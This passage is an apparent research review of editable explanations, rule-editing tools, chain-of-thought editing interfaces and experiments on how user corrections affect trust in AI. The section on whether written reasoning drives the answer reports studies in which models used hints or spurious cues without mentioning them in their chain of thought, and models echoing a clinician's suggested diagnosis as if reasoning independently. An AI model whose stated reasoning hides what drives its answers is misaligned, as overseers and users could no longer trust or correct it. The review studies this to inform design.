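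Twenty-one health professionals and students tried the tool. Nine were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation, and the other 12 were mostly nurses and students. Each made 14 decisions with the warnings and 14 without them. The network was right 10 times in each set of 14.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's score | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct final decisions | 69.7% | 82.0% |
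| Accepted a wrong score (over-reliance) | 58.4% | 37.9% |
| Rejected a right score (under-reliance) | 11.9% | 4.8% |

With warnings, people's final decisions were 14.16 percentage points more accurate than their own first answers and 12.31 points more accurate than final decisions made without warnings. Participants edited rules only after this part of the study, so editing did not contribute to these gains.

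The over-reliance figures include cases in which people had already made the same mistake as the network. People switched from a right first answer to a wrong one in 4.7% of decisions with warnings, compared with 12.7% without, which is clearer evidence of improvement. Under-reliance probably fell because the absence of a warning meant that the rules and the network agreed, which gave users two reasons to accept the score.

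Lee and Teo also measured how well different signals identify the network's errors, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Disagreement with the rules scored 0.64, compared with 0.52 for disagreement among three separately trained versions of the network and 0.46 to 0.49 for signals based on the network's own confidence. The rules therefore seem to have added information that a confidence figure would not have given.

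The rules may also have given better advice than the network. In Lee and Teo's tests, the three best rules scored about 0.91 and the network about 0.82. This comparison favors the rules, however, because the researchers had chosen them for their good results. Some participants may have improved by switching to whatever score the rules suggested. To test this, the study would have needed a group that saw the rules without the network.

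The nine therapists accepted 98.9% of right scores with the warnings and 86.4% without them, a statistically significant reduction in under-reliance. They also accepted fewer wrong scores with the warnings (43.9% versus 57.7%), but the difference was about five decisions out of 36 and could easily be chance (p = 0.40), so the effect on experts' over-reliance is uncertain.

### Edits that helped one patient and hurt others

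In the second part of the study, participants edited rules for cases where they disagreed with the network or where it had been wrong. The edits did not change the network. The tool averages the probabilities from the network and the rules, then predicts the score with the highest average.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 to the top score, and three rules give it 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, with the rest going to the middle score. The average for the top score is 0.525, so the tool predicts the top score. A therapist then tightens the second rule, which lowers its figure from 0.6 to 0.3. The average falls to 0.45, and the prediction changes to the middle score. If she had lowered the rule's figure only to 0.55, the other three figures would have kept the average above 0.5, and the prediction would not have changed.

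All participants could preview how an edit would change the model's performance. In one condition, they also saw a map of how the edit would regroup similar patients. Edits improved performance for the patient in question by 11.50 points with the simple preview and 36.38 points with the map. To gain 36 points, the model must have started at 64% or lower on these patients, well below its average of more than 80% across all patients.

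The edits didn't carry over to other patients. When Lee and Teo pooled them, edits made with the simple preview raised performance by 2.38 points, while those made with the map lowered it by 5.05. The map seems to have helped people fit a rule so closely to one patient that the rule suited others less well. Retraining the network on everyone's corrected labels caused a similar problem. Its range-of-motion scores rose by about 2 points, but its compensation scores fell by about 15, perhaps because therapists have to judge compensation differently for each patient.

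A clinic using such a tool could apply each edit only to the patient it was made for until it had tested the edit on other patients. The study provides no evidence on whether editing improves reliance, because participants never used the models to make decisions after editing them.

### Turning a user's rules into the model

In RuleEdit, the user's rule is one vote among several. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, a tool in which the user's rules can become the whole model.

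CoExplain starts with a trained neural network and builds a flowchart of yes-or-no questions (a decision tree) to imitate it. The flowchart learns from the network's predictions instead of the true answers, a method called distillation. In the experiment, the flowcharts' predictions matched those of their networks about 97% of the time.

The user can then rewrite the flowchart, and CoExplain converts the new version back into a network. Each question becomes a number close to 1 if the answer is yes and close to 0 if it is no. If two questions with values p and q must both have the answer yes, the network calculates

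p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

If either of two routes through the flowchart is enough for a prediction, it calculates

p OR q = min(1, p + q)

A network might use the rule "if the mole is at least 6 mm across and has at least three colours, then malignant". A 7 mm mole with two colours meets the first condition (p = 1) but not the second (q = 0), so the result is 0 and the network doesn't predict malignancy. If a dermatologist lowers the threshold to two colours, q and the result both become 1. The prediction has to change because the network calculates it directly from the rule she edited.

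The conversion also lets the AI improve on the user's rules. The thresholds are now ordinary numbers in a network, so standard training can adjust them to fit the data, perhaps moving 6 mm to 5.5 mm. Users can restrict the AI to such adjustments or let it add and rearrange questions. In the second case, training minimises a sum of three penalties:

error on the data + λ₁ × difference from the user's predictions + λ₂ × difference from the user's flowchart

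Users set λ₁ and λ₂ with sliders to control how far the AI may depart from what they wrote. After a revision, CoExplain distils a new flowchart, which again matches the network closely but not perfectly.

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain on 43 people aged 19 to 30 from a university. One group could only read the AI's flowchart, a second could edit it, and a third could edit it and ask the AI to refine the result. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease. To create disagreement between people and the AI, the researchers gave participants a guideline rule based on one part of the data and trained the AI on another part. Participants then guessed what the AI would predict in 20 cases per task, first without seeing the flowchart and then with it. The first two rows below are averages across the three tasks.

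| | Read only | Edit | Edit with AI refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the AI's prediction, flowchart hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Guessed the AI's prediction, flowchart visible | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it first learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the AI's flowchart into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
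| Editing time (minutes) | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing helps people understand the AI and aligns it better with their knowledge, and that AI refinement reduces the effort required. The reduction in effort is clear, but the gain in understanding is harder to interpret because the groups were guessing the predictions of different models. People who had written the rules mainly had to remember them. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." That is an advantage for someone who will keep using their own rules, but it doesn't show that editing helps people understand a model somebody else built.

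The alignment result has a similar weakness, since participants could copy the guideline in front of them. This weakness also affects the comparison with retraining. In a simulation of the heart disease task, the original model needed 148 labelled patients to match the guideline as well as CoExplain did, and Chen and colleagues estimate that labelling them would take 16 minutes. But an expert in a clinic would have to work out a good rule before entering it, which could take much longer than three or four minutes.

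Editing made the AI much less accurate on one kind of data and much more accurate on the other, so its value depends on which kind future cases resemble. A dermatologist who believes that her patients differ from those in the training data may correct a serious fault with her rules, but if she is wrong, her mistake will be built into every prediction. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate guideline.

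Chen and colleagues asked participants to guess the AI's predictions but never to decide whether to accept them, so the study didn't measure reliance. Someone could guess every prediction correctly without noticing that half of them were wrong. Editing might also encourage over-reliance. One participant trusted the AI because its predictions were in line with their own, but when an AI follows a person's rules, its predictions will tend to match that person's whether the rules are good or bad. Participants also accepted about 90% of the changes the AI suggested to their rules, which doesn't show whether they rejected the bad ones.

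### Explanations that doctors rarely edited

Doctors tested an editable explanation in Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues' *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology* (2024). The tool, Rhino-Cyt, sorts cells from the lining of the nose into nine types and counts them, which helps specialists diagnose conditions such as allergies. A redesigned version adds a short written explanation to each classification. If the explanation describes a cell as red and the doctor sees purple, she can change the stated colour. She can also mark the explanation as wrong or move the cell to another type.

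The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, with a decision tree as its second part. Corrections go into the retraining data, so they may also affect later cells.

Nine doctors, most with at least ten years' experience, used both the original and the redesigned versions to check and correct classifications that the researchers had prepared in advance with deliberate errors. Average workload was 25.0 out of 100 with the original and 23.7 with the redesign. Trust averaged 5.70 and 5.75, respectively, and questionnaire results on willingness to use the tool were also similar. None of the differences were statistically significant, though with nine participants only a large difference would have been.

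Doctors answered questions about the tool, but the evaluation didn't measure their reliance on it. It didn't compare the two versions on how often doctors caught the deliberate errors or wrongly changed correct classifications.

Very few of the doctors edited an explanation, which is more informative than their ratings. The experienced ones said they could see from the picture whether a cell was in the right group. Less experienced doctors did read the explanations, and one used them to remind herself what each type of cell looks like. This is a problem for the whole approach, because the people best able to correct an explanation had the least reason to read it. Three doctors also had trouble telling which cell in a crowded picture the text described.

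The tool didn't let the doctors express some of what they knew. Two wanted features that the explanations left out, such as the release of granules from a cell during an allergic reaction. Another pointed out that a doctor may know a cell is in the wrong group without knowing the right one. Desolda and colleagues suggest adding a category for such cells, so that the model could learn that its first answer was wrong without treating any particular alternative as right.

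Before the redesign, the researchers interviewed three other specialists. One imagined a dialogue in which the system defended its classification and asked why the doctor had rejected it. The doctors in the test mostly treated Rhino-Cyt as a fast way to sort and count cells. A doctor with hundreds of cells to check may want to fix the answer and move on, even if they like the idea of correcting the reasoning.

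### Interfaces for editing a chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought is easier to edit than a neural network because it is in ordinary language. *Vis-CoT* (2025) presents it as a diagram in which users can flag a doubtful step, remove a step and everything that follows from it, or add a new step from which the model continues. *Co-CoT* (2025) lists the model's steps in a conversation and lets the user change any of them before the model gives a final answer.

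*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called Hippo, which arranges a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate any part of the tree. Hippo also pauses to prompt users for information the reasoning depends on and only they know, such as their budget for a trip. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

Sixteen people used Hippo for one ethical dilemma and an ordinary block of reasoning text for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but refuse help. With Hippo, participants gave higher average ratings on a seven-point scale to their control over the reasoning (5.75 against 4.19), their awareness of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69) and their confidence in the decision (6.06 against 5.06). Their satisfaction with the answer did not differ reliably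 between the two.

Participants could edit the text in both versions, so the study compares two formats and can't show the effect of being allowed to edit. With plain text, only four people added their own experiences or opinions. The rest deleted passages or changed nothing, and one said they didn't know where to start. With Hippo, everyone added something, but they rarely made changes unless Hippo asked them a question. Experts may therefore make very few corrections if a tool doesn't prompt them.

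The dilemmas had no right answers, so we can't tell whether the higher confidence was justified. Seven participants said they read the final answer more cautiously after using Hippo, and seven said less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer to reflect their feedback. It is reasonable to expect the model to follow instructions, but that is no reason to think its advice is good.

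In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), eighty online participants each checked a language model's solutions to four mathematical word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. If participants found a mistake, they explained it at the step where it occurred, and the model kept the earlier steps and rewrote the rest. One group saw an ordinary chain of thought, while the other saw reasoning divided into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which.

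| | Ordinary text (43 people) | Self-contained steps (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.03 | 6.13 |
| First solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected, among those people | 60% | 36% |

The new format was reliably better only on usefulness and ease of use. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats. Correct judgements and successful corrections were lower with the new format, but not significantly. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, since the self-contained steps made the text about three times as long.

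Across the two groups, participants judged only slightly more than half of the solutions correctly, and someone who accepted every solution would have got half right. More than half of participants never recognised either of the wrong solutions, so they had no reason to correct one. Even so, they gave the system an average trust rating of about 6 out of 7. Park and colleagues likewise found that people miss many flaws in written reasoning.

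Experts might find more mistakes if they could edit a model's chain of thought, but no known study measures how such editing affects their reliance on the model. In *Editing with AI* (2025), nine eye doctors in India revised a language model's draft replies to patients' questions about cataract surgery, but they did not edit its reasoning. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that poorly supported reasoning lowered physicians' trust even when the diagnosis seemed right. It proposes that future systems let physicians select a step in the reasoning and ask for evidence or another line of reasoning.

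### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

People who edit a chain of thought usually assume that the answer depends on it. In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction depends only on the concepts, but a language model's answer has more than one source:

y = F(x, r)

Here r is the written reasoning and x is everything else the model received, such as the question, the photograph and the patient's notes. An edit changes only r, so if something in x led to the original answer without appearing in the reasoning, it can lead to the same answer again.

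A language model might call a mole malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph, but cite the mole's irregular border as the reason. It could learn this from training data in which doctors more often included a ruler when they photographed suspicious moles. If a dermatologist corrects "irregular border" to "regular border", the model might cite the worrying mix of colours instead and again answer "malignant". Her edit would remove a false statement without changing the ruler's effect on the prediction.

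Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), for example by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. They found that the models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

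Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others put hints about the answer into the questions. The models often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. In the other cases, someone editing the reasoning would have found no mention of the hint to remove. Newer models may behave differently, so developers would need to repeat such tests on the model they plan to use.

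An interface can make this problem harder to notice. Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning that are closest in meaning to each sentence of the answer. Pang and colleagues point out that this similarity doesn't show that one caused the other. A user could reasonably take a highlighted step for the source of a mistake and spend time correcting it to no effect.

A model can also follow an edit too readily. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines what happens when clinicians give a language model a provisional diagnosis before asking for its opinion. Their input can steer the model towards right or wrong advice, and they may not notice because the result can read like independent reasoning. If the dermatologist's edit changes the answer to "benign", the border may have been the deciding factor, or the model's answer may simply match her view.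 Either way, she shouldn't count the new answer as a second opinion.

Developers could tell these possibilities apart by running the model many times on the same case. If it answers "malignant" in 90 of 100 runs with its original reasoning and in 88 of 100 after a true correction, the corrected step had little influence. If the figure falls to 40, the step mattered, but they should also try a false correction that the photograph plainly contradicts. If that lowers the figure just as much, the model is following the text regardless of what the photograph shows.

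The tools in this section differ in how much besides the edit can affect the answer:

| What the user edits | What else affects the answer |
|---|---|
| Rules in CoExplain, before AI refinement | Only the facts of the case that the rules ask about |
| Rules in CoExplain, after AI refinement | Any changes the AI made, some of which the flowchart may not show |
| Rules in RuleEdit | The unchanged neural network, which still has a vote |
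| A language model's chain of thought | The original question and anything the model learned in training |

Some designs give language models a structure closer to the first row. *AI Chains* (2021) splits a task into steps, each a new request to the model, and lets users edit the output of one step before it goes into the next. If the later step receives only that output, the model can't return to the original material and repeat its mistake. Its training still affects how it responds to an edit, so the result is less predictable than with a rule.

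Chen and colleagues also suggest having a language model read the existing rules and propose changes, with CoExplain then turning the revised rules into the model that makes the prediction. Because users could inspect and edit each rule first, wrong or incomplete reasoning by the language model would not directly affect any patient's result. The researchers have tried this only as a demonstration. CoExplain works with tables of named measurements, so for photographs or doctors' notes, another model would first have to extract those measurements, and its mistakes would pass into the rules.

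## Experiments in which giving feedback lowered trust or left it unchanged

When a dermatologist corrects a model's concept or line of reasoning, the correction usually changes only the prediction for that patient. If the model treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, she will have to correct it again for the next patient whose photograph includes a ruler. To remove the mistake permanently, developers have to change the model itself, for example by retraining it on users' corrections.

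### How corrections retrain a model

In the simplest kind of correction, the dermatologist relabels a mole as benign, and the photograph is added to the training data with the new label. The label does not explain why the old answer was wrong, so the model may need many such photographs before it stops basing its predictions on the ruler.

Users can also point out the features that matter. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compares this with labelling examples, using a program that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. The program had learned from only 16 emails and sorted 76.5% of the test emails correctly. Adding 20 emails labelled by one participant raised this to 83.6% on average. Other participants named the three words in each email that best indicated its sport. The researchers raised each word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant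 chose and lowered it by 20% for the other, which brought accuracy to 86.2%.

A third method penalises the model for using features that a user calls irrelevant. During retraining, developers minimise

prediction error + λ × reliance on the rejected features

where a larger λ gives the user's objection more weight. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method for image models, applies such a penalty whenever the model responds to image patches that users have rejected.

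CBDebug, a newer method for concept bottleneck models, changes the training data instead (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*). A user first deletes unwanted concepts, such as "beach" in a model that identifies birds. Deletion alone may not work, because the remaining concepts can carry some of the same information, and a model that depended heavily on the deleted ones may have little else to base its predictions on.

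Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Half the training photographs show each kind, and 95% of the birds appear against their usual background. CBDebug first records how strongly the rejected background concepts appear in each photograph, using the model's own concept scores. It then makes a second copy of these records with the bird labels shuffled, so that bird and background no longer go together. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a given combination of label and background comes from the shuffled copy, and each photograph gets the weight

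u = η / (1 − η)

Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so η is 0.34 and the weight is 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the original and 25% of the copy, so η is 0.91 and the weight is 10. With these weights, all four combinations count equally and the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also adds pictures of rejected concepts to some of the low-weight photographs without changing their labels, for instance by blending bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water, and then retrains the model.

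Six people chose which concepts to remove from two kinds of model. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| | PIP-Net (concepts are image patches) | Post-hoc CBM (concepts are words) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

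Ordinary retraining on the same biased photographs brought the problem back. In one model, new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" replaced the ones that had disappeared. CBDebug did better, though its results for the second model varied widely between sessions.

Changing a model for everyone can also do harm, as some rule edits in RuleEdit did. When a language model stood in for the user on a set of celebrity photographs, CBDebug raised accuracy for the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.39 to 0.58, which is still close to chance. Enouen and Galhotra measured changes in the models but not whether the people who had corrected the models trusted them more.

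### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less if they had given it feedback. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A simulated AI had drawn a box around each face it detected. In 18 of the photographs, it had missed a face or boxed something that wasn't a face.

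All participants said whether the system was right about each photograph. One group also had to fix its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. The other group heard only that their answers would go to the researchers.

The corrections had no effect on accuracy, because the researchers had decided in advance where the 18 mistakes would fall. They placed them so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

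People who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both). This happened whether the system got better, got worse or stayed the same. Trust was the average agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." Correction had a modest effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants noticed whether the system had improved, but this had no detectable effect on how much they trusted it.

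Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise when the system seemed to respond to corrections. They suggest fixing a mistake takes more effort than approving a right answer, so people remember the mistakes better. They also acknowledge that people may have disliked the extra work.

The two groups differed both in whether they made corrections and in whether they believed the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied these two factors separately with 107 people and a system that was always 80% accurate. Believing that the system was learning made no difference to any measure. People who made corrections were more likely than those who only judged the photographs to think the system had got worse (p < 0.05). Their estimates of its accuracy were also lower, but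 not quite significantly, and their trust did not differ significantly.

The paper's abstract says correcting the system lowered trust in this setting, which is a stronger claim than the new analysis supports. The experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. The evidence that correcting a system makes it look worse is therefore better than the evidence that correcting it reduces trust.

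The 2026 paper adds two experiments in which a program decided whether passages came from computer science or history textbooks. Some participants could change the list of words the program gave as its reasons. Giving feedback affected neither trust nor perceived accuracy. People in every group thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed the same.

### Explanations with and without a way to respond

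Smith-Renner and colleagues used their email sorter to test whether explanations are more frustrating when people can't act on them. In each of two experiments, 180 online workers reviewed 20 emails alongside the program's answers. The first experiment used the weak version described above, which was right about 15 of the 20. The second used a version with more training, which was right about 18.

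Half the participants saw an explanation, which was the three words that had most influenced the answer. Some participants gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each label, and the rest named three important words for each email. The researchers told those giving feedback that the program would learn from it after the last email. The table shows how many people agreed, at least slightly, that they would trust the program to sort their boss's emails. Each figure comes from about 30 people.

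| | Weak program, no explanation | Weak program, explanation | Strong program, no explanation | Strong program, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 57% | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| Corrected labels | 73% | 38% | 70% | 77% |
| Named important words | 77% | 45% | 63% | 83% |

With the weak program, explanations lowered trust and both kinds of feedback raised it. The effects on frustration were the opposite. Of the people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, 73% said using the program would frustrate them, compared with 50% of those who had neither and 23% of those who named important words without seeing an explanation.

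Explanations increased frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could give feedback, and a statistical test showed no interaction between explanations and feedback. The results therefore don't quite support the idea that people resent seeing a flaw they can't fix. Participants' comments suggest that the explanations mainly showed them how poor the program was. Among those who saw explanations, 81% gave a reason along the lines of "not good enough", compared with 26% of those who didn't.

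That loss of trust may have been justified. A program that recognises hockey emails by irrelevant words could easily misclassify new emails, and people who saw only its answers had less chance to notice the problem. The explanations may therefore have brought people's trust closer to the program's actual reliability while making the experience worse.

With the strong program, the effects of feedback depended on whether people saw explanations. When people weren't shown the words the program relied on, asking them to name important words lowered trust from 90% to 63% in the table. This was the only pairwise difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Perhaps being asked for so much help made people think a good program was unfinished. Neither feedback nor explanations had a reliable effect on frustration, which was low throughout.

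### Correcting explanations as a form of training

Even if the model never learns from feedback, people who practise finding faults in its reasoning might become better at judging when to accept its advice. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 online workers who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

Participants judged ten reviews, did eight training tasks, and then judged ten more reviews. For each of the twenty reviews outside training, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and answered again. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set.

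In the training tasks, three of the four groups adjusted the highlights they thought were wrong and said whether the AI's answer was correct. They then learned whether they were right and which highlights they should have changed. The fourth group, a control, judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

| Groups that corrected explanations | Before training | After training |
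|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The training did not help people choose between good and bad advice. They relied on the AI less after training, although copying it every time would have made 80% of their decisions correct. Their average scores on the trust questionnaire also fell slightly, but not significantly.

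He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses made people underestimate it. The training gave a misleading picture of those weaknesses, because the AI was right in only four of the eight tasks. But the evidence that the training caused the decline is weak, because the changes from the first ten reviews to the last ten did not differ reliably between the groups, including the control group. Tiredness could also have lowered everyone's accuracy, since sessions averaged 51 minutes.

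The order of the training tasks made no reliable difference either, though reliance fell most in the group that saw the AI's worst performances first. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) studied order more directly in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

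In the first experiment (359 people), the AI placed 24 of 40 boxes correctly. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Average ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7. The only effect on behaviour was that early errors made people slightly less likely to follow bad advice. When the AI misplaced a box on a difficult photograph, people who had seen most of the errors early left their own box overlapping it by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups.

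In the second experiment (354 people), participants corrected 40 boxes, waited while the AI supposedly learned from all users' corrections, and then corrected 40 more. The AI's accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80% in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% for everyone in the second. Afterwards, the groups did not differ reliably in their ratings or in how much they agreed with the AI.

Pesenti and colleagues take this as a sign that people may reset their expectations after an update. That would help developers who retrain a model, because users wouldn't hold the early version's failures against the new one. Nourani and colleagues' entomology students were more inclined to hold early failures against the system, but nobody had told them that it had changed. Everyone in Pesenti and colleagues' experiments made corrections, so the results can't show whether making corrections affects trust.

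### When an update changes the explanation

Retraining a model on users' corrections may change the reasons it gives, even where its answers stay the same. Wang and Yin (2023) isolated the effect of changed reasons in *Watch Out for Updates*. Participants made 15 decisions with an AI's help, heard that the AI was being updated, and made 15 more. After the update, everyone saw the same predictions, but the two features highlighted as the reasons for each prediction stayed the same for some people and changed partly or almost completely for others.

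The changes did not reliably affect how often people's final decisions matched the AI's. Their effect on reported trust depended on whether the new reasons made sense to people. In an experiment about poisonous mushrooms with 361 people, few of whom knew much about the subject, trust did not change reliably.

In two other experiments, people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. In one, with 394 people, the AI at first highlighted odd features, such as the month in which a borrower opened their first credit account. For some participants, it then switched to sensible ones, such as income and credit score. Their trust rose by 0.27 standard deviations more than that of people whose explanations stayed the same. In the other, with 412 people, the AI switched from sensible features to odd ones, and trust fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Both estimates were just short of statistical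 significance, but among participants who had understood the original explanations best, the effects were about twice as large and statistically significant.

A model whose explanations change from rulers to irregular borders may therefore gain a dermatologist's trust before she knows whether it has become more accurate. Some extra trust is reasonable, since a model that uses medically relevant features is more likely to work on new patients. However, Wang and Yin also found that people who noticed the largest changes tended to think the new model was more accurate, even in the mushroom experiment, where they had little basis for judging the new reasons. Users may assume that an update is an improvement. These participants didn't correct the AI themselves, so the experiments can't show whether people would react more strongly to a change they had asked for.

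### Why the results differ

One possible reason for the drop in trust is that correcting errors draws attention to them. This fits the 2020 face-detection experiment, where both groups saw the same 18 mistakes but only one had to correct them. It also fits the rise in trust in the weak email sorter, where people gave feedback on every email, so the extra work was not concentrated on the mistakes.

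Nobody measured what participants remembered, though, so annoyance at the work remains a possible explanation. Researchers could test whether attention to errors or the work itself lowers trust by asking one group to redraw every box, including the correct ones. This group should trust the system more than people who redraw only the wrong boxes if attention to errors is the problem, and less if the work is. A running count of right and wrong answers might also help people who remember mistakes too well.

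People may also lose trust because they expect their feedback to improve the system and it doesn't. After using the weak email sorter, 82% of those who had given feedback thought it would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong, compared with 53% of those who had given none. But disappointment doesn't explain the face-detection results. Correcting lowered trust even when the system improved, and in the later experiment it made no difference whether people believed the system was learning. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, people whose AI fell from 80% to 60% after the supposed update trusted it about as much as those whose AI rose from 40% to 60%.

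Expectations may explain the increase in trust better than the decrease. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the program would learn from their feedback, then asked about trust before participants could see whether it had. The participants may have been rating the better program they expected. That expectation was partly right, because their feedback did improve the program when the researchers applied it later. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants rated a system after watching it work for three rounds. Nobody in the experiments on faces, emails or hotel reviews saw a model that had learned from their corrections, so it is unclear how long the higher trust would last.

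In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues propose a different possible explanation for why feedback lowered perceived accuracy in one task and not the other. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so correcting it means fixing an obvious mistake. Choosing the most important words in a passage is partly a matter of opinion, and people may feel that they are teaching the program to think as they do. This explanation doesn't fit the email experiment so well. Whether an email is about hockey is hardly a matter of opinion, yet correcting the labels raised trust in the weak program. A diagnosis that a biopsy can settle is more like the face task, while choosing which features of a mole matter most is more like the textbook task.

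Trust may also fall because it was too high to begin with, in which case the fall is an improvement. This is plausible for people who saw the weak email sorter's explanations, but the other data don't support it. The face-detection participants who made corrections underestimated the system's accuracy, and people who changed concepts in Bogani and colleagues' experiments underrated the model. He and colleagues' three correction groups guessed before their training that the AI had been right about roughly six reviews out of ten, when it had been right about eight. Their estimates were no closer after the training.
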